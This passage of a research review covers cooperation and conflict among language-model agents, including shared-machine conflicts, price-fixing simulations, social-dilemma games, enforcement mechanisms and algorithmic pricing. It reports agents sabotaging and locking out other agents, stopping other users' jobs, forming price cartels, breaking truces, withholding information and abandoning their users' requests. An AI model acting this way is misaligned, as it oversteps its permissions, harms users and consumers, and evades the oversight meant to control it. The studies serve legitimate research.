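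These groups may also fail because every member is a copy of the same model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The identical branch names and compilers are most likely to disappear in a mixed group. Regmi and colleagues' town also changed a great deal when they replaced the model behind every agent, with median wealth falling by 23%, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. Their results therefore describe one model's habits more than how agents in general would behave in an economy.

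Other failures probably don't depend on the agents being copies of the same model. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one person knows. An agent that orders dinner before a message arrives would make the same mistake with any partner. Companies may run many copies of one popular model, in which case experiments on copies are realistic.

destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard got better results from teams of models with complementary strengths than from teams of a single model. They also found that groups beyond a certain size can split into camps that read the same evidence differently. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget setting, a mixed team might do better because a more active model would start jobs while the others waited. But the GPT and Qwen models were also the ones that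 stopped other users' jobs, and Opus 5, which never did so, might simply lose its share.

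## Experiments on agents whose goals conflict

The groups in the last section could usually have satisfied all or nearly all of their users. When agents have incompatible instructions, at least one user cannot get what they asked for, and the agents need a way to decide who that will be.

### Three agents, one program

Anthropic studied this in the experiment where three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. The program sat on a machine that all three could reach, and each run lasted four hours. The researchers ran the test 120 times per model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

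- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents stop taking part.
- **Truce:** all three agree on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disguised their own and cut off each other's access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked a person to step in.

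The 98% describes only how the runs ended, so it doesn't show that more capable models behave better. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by locking the others out, and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a company's live system, the lockout would have done its damage by then. Anthropic concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with its other abilities, and that a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner.

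Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers how the other agents will react, and how it uses its independence. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' reactions and kept escalating. Developers want agents that get past obstacles without asking for help, but here the obstacle was another agent's legitimate work. In one run, Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access could harm real colleagues, and weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. A lockout was possible because Mythos Preview had administrator rights on the shared machine, and a company could withhold those rights.

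A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program or otherwise performed best, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. The contest worked as a commitment device because the agents agreed to it beforehand and kept to the result. But the losers gave up on what their users had asked for, under a rule no user had chosen. The agent writing in Rust, one of the three languages, had also looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

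### Sellers that agree on prices

Rivals can also settle a conflict at someone else's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all of them paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

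Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement is, because identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge the same price, though it would be close to cost. Anthropic describes the matching prices as collusion without saying how far above cost they were.

In theory, collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Suppose *n* sellers split the customers equally at a high price. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets all the customers for one round and then earns nothing if the others start a permanent price war. Keeping to the high price is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is one half for two sellers, two thirds for three and seven eighths for eight.

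Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* surveys studies in which language models kept prices 15 to 25% above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Two sellers could keep prices high reliably, three or four occasionally failed to, and five or more had difficulty doing so for long. In other simulations, agents avoided competing by each specialising in a different product.

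Anthropic's larger groups may have done better because all their members were copies of one model. Anthropic warns that agents that behave alike can fail to compete in the way that normally keeps prices down. But being alike does not always help agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

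### Cartels among different models

Different models compete in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as possible. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Training seems to be part of the cause. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the cartels, along with lying and refusing refunds, to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. He writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by the model, but it also performed worse in the simulation.

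The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices.

Agreements between these agents often fail. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a contest in which Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

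Sol cut its price by one cent per bottle to try to win its rivals' customers. Undercutting them was defection in a prisoner's dilemma, although the immediate saving for customers was small.

Agents can collude on things other than prices. In a 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech, pairs of agents jointly ignored a rule.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these models are more likely to free-ride, meaning they benefit from what others contribute without contributing themselves.

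*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models with and without reasoning in single-round games. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a pool. The pool is doubled and shared equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back 50 points from that contribution. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

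| | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off or on) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Models in all four families cooperated less with reasoning, but the size of the difference varied greatly. DeepSeek's V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more than 90% of the time even with it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. The other rows compare separately released models, which may differ in other ways.

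Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. The steps may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more time to think.

When four models played together for ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of o1, which free-rode. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o then cooperated less and less.

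In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game, of 15 rounds, in which agents could punish free-riders. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Members could contribute tokens to their group's pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally among them. In one of the groups, members also received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. With everyone in this group and nothing spent on rewards or punishments, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

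The researchers counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini did this 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while none of the four models without reasoning did. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most of those four, averaging 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game is based on. People mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, whereas all the models preferred to reward.

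The results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, are harder to interpret. When set to reason briefly, it free-rode 7% of the time and contributed 9.3 tokens on average. At the highest setting, it free-rode more often, 30% of the time, but also contributed more on average, 12.6 tokens, because many of its agents contributed a lot. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the highest setting and o1-preview only once each.

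Newer evidence from Tewolde and colleagues challenges the idea that reasoning causes models to defect. In their single-round games without a cooperation mechanism, recent models defected whether or not they were reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case because it defected even when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, whereas the researchers prompted Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, to reason in steps. They suggest that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even a model that answers immediately may have learned the same behavior.

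The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of these games, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game, whereas it contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's version. The financial incentive was the same in both versions, since a player got back half of what it contributed. But Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps. Such differences in prompting can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

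It may also be misleading to call reasoning models uncooperative. In the auction experiment described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a language model rated the sellers' conduct for illegality on a scale of 10. These are some of the shares of games that scored 7 or more:

| Model | Games with strong signs of collusion |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o3 | 51% |
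| Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 36% |
| Grok 3 Mini, high reasoning | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| Grok 3, no reasoning | 19% |

R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, yet here it colluded far more often than V3. In one auction, Grok 4 wrote a scheme for sellers to take turns and told one of them when to sit out. Such a scheme is worth joining only if more auctions will follow. One explanation for R1's behavior in both studies is that reasoning models are quicker to do what benefits them, which means defecting in a single round and colluding when they can talk and meet again. Grok 3 Mini does not fit this explanation well, though, and o3, which did the rating, was also one of the sellers. The explanation also fails to account for the ten-round games, where o1's selfish play left its groups poorer.

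### Negotiating with strangers

In real negotiations, agents also have to talk others into cooperating. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest that tested this in five worlds made of text:

- friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one;
- fruit merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike;
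- the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

The contest succeeded the Melting Pot competition, where agents could win at strangers' expense. To prevent this, the new contest's designers tried to choose mostly situations in which an agent does well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative partners to see whether agents would let themselves be exploited. Entrants wrote the software around the language model, such as its memory and instructions, without knowing the final scenarios or the other players. Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team could not win by using a better one.

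Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

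The agents seem to have failed more from a lack of skill than from unwillingness to cooperate. They lost track of their goals, and the underlying model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Gemma 2 was a small model even then, so the scores are not a guide to what current models can do. Several entrants also said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

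### Are the agents only following instructions?

One objection to much of this evidence is that an agent told to maximise its points or profits is following its instructions when it free-rides or fixes prices. Its behaviour would then reveal more about those instructions than about the model.

In the single-round games in Tewolde and colleagues' study, the objection is right that the models were following an instruction to be selfish. The researchers gave that instruction deliberately, because a game is a true social dilemma only if the points capture everything the player cares about. Defection in these games shows that the models understood the incentives, but it isn't evidence that they would be selfish without the instruction.

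But the models in the two 2025 studies free-rode without such an instruction. Li and Shirado told their models only the rules and that everything else was uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal or hint about how to behave. A model might still defect because a prompt about points and payoffs resembles an economics exercise, where defecting is the expected answer. To check for this kind of effect, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story for two of their models, Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, and the difference between them largely remained. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 withheld information even though it was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue.

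Instructions also leave open how an agent should reach its goal. In the Arena, every agent was trying to make money, but only some proposed cartels, and Anthropic's change to the training of Opus 4.8 reduced the collusion. Ignorance of the law does not fully explain the collusion. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar agreements. In the rewriting experiment, the instructions were about translating a program, and the agents came up with the sabotage themselves.

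A company that plans to tell its agents to maximise profit can take little reassurance from the objection, even where it holds. People who give such instructions normally assume that the agents will stay within the law. Anthropic makes the same point about an agent told to buy shoes, which should understand that its user also cares about size and price even if the user doesn't say so. Whether pricing software already raises prices in real markets is a separate question.

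## Experiments that compare mechanisms among language-model agents

Language models that defect in a single-round game might still cooperate if a mechanism makes cooperation in their interest. In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all make full cooperation an equilibrium, but agents still have to find that equilibrium and expect their partners to find it too. Tewolde and colleagues were the first to compare all four mechanisms on the same models and games, using the CoopEval benchmark.

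### How CoopEval works

CoopEval uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which count as two models. The six models play the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which three players can pay into a pool that grows by half, and two other dilemmas:

- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each gains by going just below the other, which pushes both down to 2, although both would earn 5 by choosing 5.
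- **Trust game:** An investor who has already entrusted 1 unit to a business owner can entrust another 4, and the business multiplies all of it by four. The owner decides whether to share the proceeds without knowing what the investor chose. If the investor invests, both get 10 when the owner shares, but the owner gets 20 and the investor nothing when the owner keeps everything. An investor who expects this won't invest, and both then get 4.

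The researchers ran every match-up three times, which came to 8,586 decisions per model. They told the models to maximise their own points and gave the moves neutral labels so that the models would not just recall a famous game. Under the repetition and reputation mechanisms, agents saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round.

In CoopEval, the agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves, as in the theory. It therefore tests both whether models can write a good rule and whether they follow one.

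### Contracts and mediators did best

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the average payoff if everyone cooperates fully. First-order reputation covers only a partner's recent moves, while higher-order reputation also covers those of the partner's earlier partners.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
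|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Higher-order reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| First-order reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Most of the contracts' lead comes from the public goods game. One likely reason is that a player who retaliates against a free-rider there by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, who cooperated, whereas a contract can charge the free-rider alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition was nearly as good as a contract, and in the trust game it was better. However, the trust game's scores measure how often investors invested, not how often owners repaid them, because the two payoffs add up to 20 whether the owner shares or keeps everything.

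Group averages also don't show which models gained. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone cooperates. Claude's average is very uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.62, but Tewolde and colleagues did find that Claude could be too generous towards models that sometimes defected.

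In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Most votes, on both contracts and mediators, produced at least one proposal that everyone approved of. The difference between the two mechanisms arose mainly after the vote, when GPT-4o and Qwen usually accepted the winning contract but often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

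The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what the other players would rationally do. They rarely needed to care about the group to cooperate, and these mechanisms are meant to work without such concern.

### How selection changed the results

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models and applied 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The average score rose to 99% under repetition and to 100% under mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%.

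It fell because a defector earns more than a cooperator from the same partner. GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often without a mechanism, so it earned the least and its share shrank. The other models then had no cooperative model left to exploit, and their payoffs fell as well.

A mediator reverses this. Suppose a share *p* of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma delegate to a mediator and the rest defect. The mediator cooperates if both players delegate and otherwise defects. A delegator gets 2 from another delegator and 1 from a defector, for an average of 1 + *p*, while a defector always gets 1. Delegators therefore earn more however rare they are, and their advantage grows as their share grows.

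When the game is repeated, whether selection favours cooperation depends on the starting mix of strategies. If every agent either plays grim trigger or always defects, and the chance of another round is 80%, grim trigger scores higher only when more than a quarter of agents play it. Below that share, selection favours defection. The six models were cooperative enough for selection to favour cooperation, but a population that started with mostly defectors might have stayed that way.

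Selection was also limited to the six models, so no new strategies could appear, and none of the models had been trained to exploit the others. The high scores show that cooperative models can drive out less cooperative ones in this set, but a developer might still build an agent that does better by exploiting the cooperative models. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to later work.

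### Why reputation did badly

Reputation works only if a good record brings better treatment, and in CoopEval it did not. Models punished partners that had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80 to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent had little to gain from building a good record.

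In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions also free-rode or undercut at rates of 50 to 100%. Early defection spreads further under reputation than under repetition, where it affects only one relationship. Under reputation, partners change every round, so each defector gives many agents a reason to defect in return, and this then appears in the records of the agents who retaliate.

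The agents also had no common rule for interpreting the records. In the theoretical equilibrium, everyone agrees on which defections were justified punishment. With mediators and contracts, the agents could vote for one explicit rule, but with reputation each had to guess how future partners would judge its behaviour. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations included uncertainty about other players' intentions. Building a norm into the mechanism, for example by labelling each agent good or bad, might help, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

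The theory shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, so the poor results do not contradict it. When records cover just three rounds, as they do here, even that equilibrium may depend on threats that agents would have no incentive to carry out.

Scores fell when agents could expect more rounds, which is harder to explain. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order reputation, the score dropped from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. In theory, a higher chance of another round should have given agents more reason to protect their reputations. Tewolde and colleagues' suspicion that models handle long histories poorly would not explain the drop, because the agents saw three rounds in each case.

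There is only weak evidence that the extra detail in higher-order records did harm. Higher-order reputation scored lower in all four games under the main settings, but it scored higher in two of five cases when the researchers varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma.

Reputation worked best in a stag hunt that the researchers added as a check. The models averaged 4.96 out of 5 with first-order reputation and 4.89 with higher-order reputation, compared with 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without a mechanism. In a stag hunt, no agent gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so a reputation record only has to give agents confidence that their partner will cooperate. The best mechanism may therefore depend on whether agents have an incentive to defect or only doubt that others will cooperate.

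### Contracts in code and in everyday language

CoopEval's contracts only attach payments to a few possible moves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more complicated negotiation. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

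Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for a partner's later move, but nothing enforces the promise. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In the formal version, another language model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payers, which both players had to approve. Software then made the payments. In the everyday-language version, a language model acting as judge instead reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

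On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a formal contract, and 46% with an everyday-language contract.

Everyday-language and formal contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to make further deals. Players with everyday-language contracts made half as many of these deals (0.7 per game against 1.4). When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with formal contracts. Vague agreements seem to have made players think they had already solved the problem.

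On boards where one player could finish alone, formal contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. This can happen because an equal exchange of moves leaves the stronger player's score unchanged. That player can finish alone in six moves and keep 10 of its 16 chips, for a score of 70. It loses 5 points for each move it covers for its partner and saves 5 for each move its partner covers for it. About half of the formal contracts on these boards were equal exchanges. The stronger player could have asked for more and still left its partner better off, but the models seldom found such a deal.

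When the players could instead trade points for reaching the goal, the contracts became much less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player received any points from the other. The form of a contract can therefore affect both whether agents cooperate and how they divide the gains.

### Commitments that prevent a bank run

In the games so far, the rewards stay fixed while the agents play. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied situations in which each decision changes what is left for everyone else:

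- **Bank run:** Fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can survive if they stay, but many withdrawals force it to sell assets at a loss.
- **Debt rollover:** Eight lenders decide at different times whether to demand repayment or extend their loans.
- **Crowdfunding:** Fifteen investors decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs fourteen pledges.

These situations resemble a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. A depositor who stays does well if the others stay, but may lose money if they leave.

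Fu and colleagues ran each situation five times with each of seven models. They compared a baseline, in which agents could not communicate, with three kinds of commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay participants for a binding promise to stay. In the second, an unpaid agreement, the same party asks for that promise without payment, but signers can leave after giving notice. In the third, a coalition, participants organise themselves and can see how much other members have committed. The table gives the share of runs in which the bank survived, the borrower repaid its debts or the project launched.

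| | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Paying agents to stay worked less well than unpaid agreements, except in crowdfunding. A bank that promises compensation takes on more debt, which brings it closer to failure, so the banks made few offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units with payment, 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

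Fu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of communication from that of compensation, because the unpaid schemes also gave participants more information about one another and let them leave. The experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that communication matters more. Their claim that payment was never the best design is true of total payoffs but not of success rates. Claude Sonnet's crowdfunding projects launched in all five runs with payment and in none of the fifteen without it.

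Committing funds early seems to have helped a great deal. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early commitments gave the remaining agents a reason to stay. But agents willing to commit early may also be less likely to panic, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

How well the mechanisms worked also depended heavily on the model. The two OpenAI models lost all ten of their bank runs in the baseline, and still lost seven to nine out of ten with each kind of commitment. Claude Sonnet went from succeeding in none of its five runs to succeeding in all five with a coalition.

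### Programs that agents write for each other to read

Agents that can read each other's programs can in theory cooperate without outside enforcement. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests whether language models can do this. The researchers first gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models made more mistakes with programs that acted randomly.

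In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. They played ten matches, and after each one, each agent could study the other's program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, and some to use deception where it helped.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the agents may have found that reciprocity was enough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether readable code would produce cooperation in a single round, where reciprocity is impossible.

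Selection favoured cooperation in CoopEval, but it did not always do so in this experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over under replicator dynamics, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. Reading code may make cooperation possible, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to drive out agents that try to exploit others.

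### Talk and a universal rule in a shared fishery

Much of this work follows an earlier experiment with no enforcement. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model shared a lake that could hold up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose their catches, saw what everyone had taken and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent took 20 tons from a full lake, no fish would be left, but they could take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons would grow back to 100.

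The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent games about grazing and pollution. Most of the fifteen models never did. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit reduced GPT-4o's success rate to 33%. The other agents could complain to the newcomer or take more themselves, but they had no way to fine or exclude it.

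When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from games played by the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. Discussion can help agents in a repeated game agree on a limit, and they can then see who breaks it.

The researchers also tested an appeal based on the moral question "What if everybody did that?" They told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. However, the stated amount was the exact sustainable limit, which many models could not work out for themselves, so the improvement may have come from that information rather than from moral reasoning.

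Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the extra sentence, while smaller models failed without it. This result fits the arithmetic explanation, but they ran each setting only three times. They also found that stronger models could lead weaker ones in the same group to fish more sustainably.

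### Written rules and enforced rules against collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced penalties with the simplest way to try to stop agents from colluding, which is to tell them not to. In its simulated market, two firms repeatedly decide how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The firms cannot talk, but they can collude by each specialising in one good and leaving the other to their rival.

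The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. Severe collusion was the outcome in 50% of runs without any rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt, and 5.6% with enforcement. The difference between no rules and the written ban could easily be chance.

The enforcement system was an ordinary program that watched the firms' output for signs of collusion. It began with warnings, then imposed fines of 35, 75 and finally 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Firms could also earn relief by competing again. The logic is that a selfish firm will stop colluding if

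*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *S* is the expected penalty if caught, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200.

The threat of penalties alone was not enough, and the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The written ban affected the models differently. On a four-point scale of collusion, the score for pairs of Grok agents fell from 3.2 to 2.4 under the ban, while the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

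The results may overstate the improvement. The researchers scored collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the enforcement program used the same two signs to decide whom to punish. Firms could therefore improve their scores by avoiding those signs without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall came from fines, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

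### Free enforcement, small games and few repeats

Agents in these experiments generally did better when software carried out precise terms than when they had to rely on promises, instructions or their own interpretation of past events. The everyday-language contracts did worse than no contract at all even though a judge enforced them, so enforcement alone was not enough. Reputation had a similar weakness, because agents had to interpret the records themselves. Both results suggest that agents need a rule they all understand the same way, although none of the studies tested this directly.

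In the contract experiments, enforcement cost nothing because software transferred the chips and points, without lawyers, delays or disputes. Even a small enforcement cost could change which mechanism is best. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, agents' average payoffs were 1.84 with contracts and 1.77 with repetition, which needs no enforcer. Repetition would be the better choice if enforcing a contract reduced each agent's payoff by more than about 0.07 per round, or 4%.

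The software also had accurate information. Agents could not forge their records in CoopEval or overstate their commitments in the financial experiments, and the market's enforcement program had complete data on what each firm produced. A real enforcer might have to decide whether a late delivery was a breach of contract or an accident, and could punish the wrong agent.

Most of the games were also small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that many economic simulations have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. The financial experiments had up to fifteen participants, but all of them ran on the same model. In most of the games, the researchers also told agents exactly what each outcome was worth, while agents working for real clients may have to estimate their own payoffs and guess everyone else's.

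Few of the experiments had many repeats. Wyse and colleagues ran each board once per contract type for five of their six models. Fu and colleagues ran each combination five times, but a model that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed in all five runs about one time in thirteen. CoopEval has far more decisions in total, but it covers only four dilemmas, and its results differ greatly between them. With a different choice of games, repetition might have matched mediation or even contracts. The finding that reputation performs poorly is more secure, because both forms of reputation scored below repetition, mediation and contracts in all four dilemmas.

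## What deployed agents and markets have shown

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from markets where programs set or suggest prices, because companies have used pricing software for much longer than language-model agents. In simulated markets, such programs often keep prices high without being programmed to. Researchers have looked for the same effect at German petrol stations and in American rental housing.

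### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the authorities in real time. Officials suspected that stations were keeping prices high and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest petrol. But the rule also gives a station's software access to every rival's prices.

Software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured its effect on stations' margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices). Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version in an article with the same title.

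Stations did not announce whether they used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such measures changed sharply within four weeks. In the later version of the study, about 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

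Adopters might also have had better managers or busier locations than other stations, so the researchers relied on decisions made at brand headquarters. A brand can subsidise software for all its stations, so a station is more likely to adopt if many others of its brand do, whatever its own manager or location is like. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could be biased if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time.

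Two results in the 2021 draft suggest that margins rose because competition weakened, not just because the software predicted demand better. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitors nearby, although better predictions should have helped those stations too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins were about 38% higher when both had adopted the software than when neither had, but they did not change when only one had. Software that only made its user better at pricing should have helped a lone adopter too.

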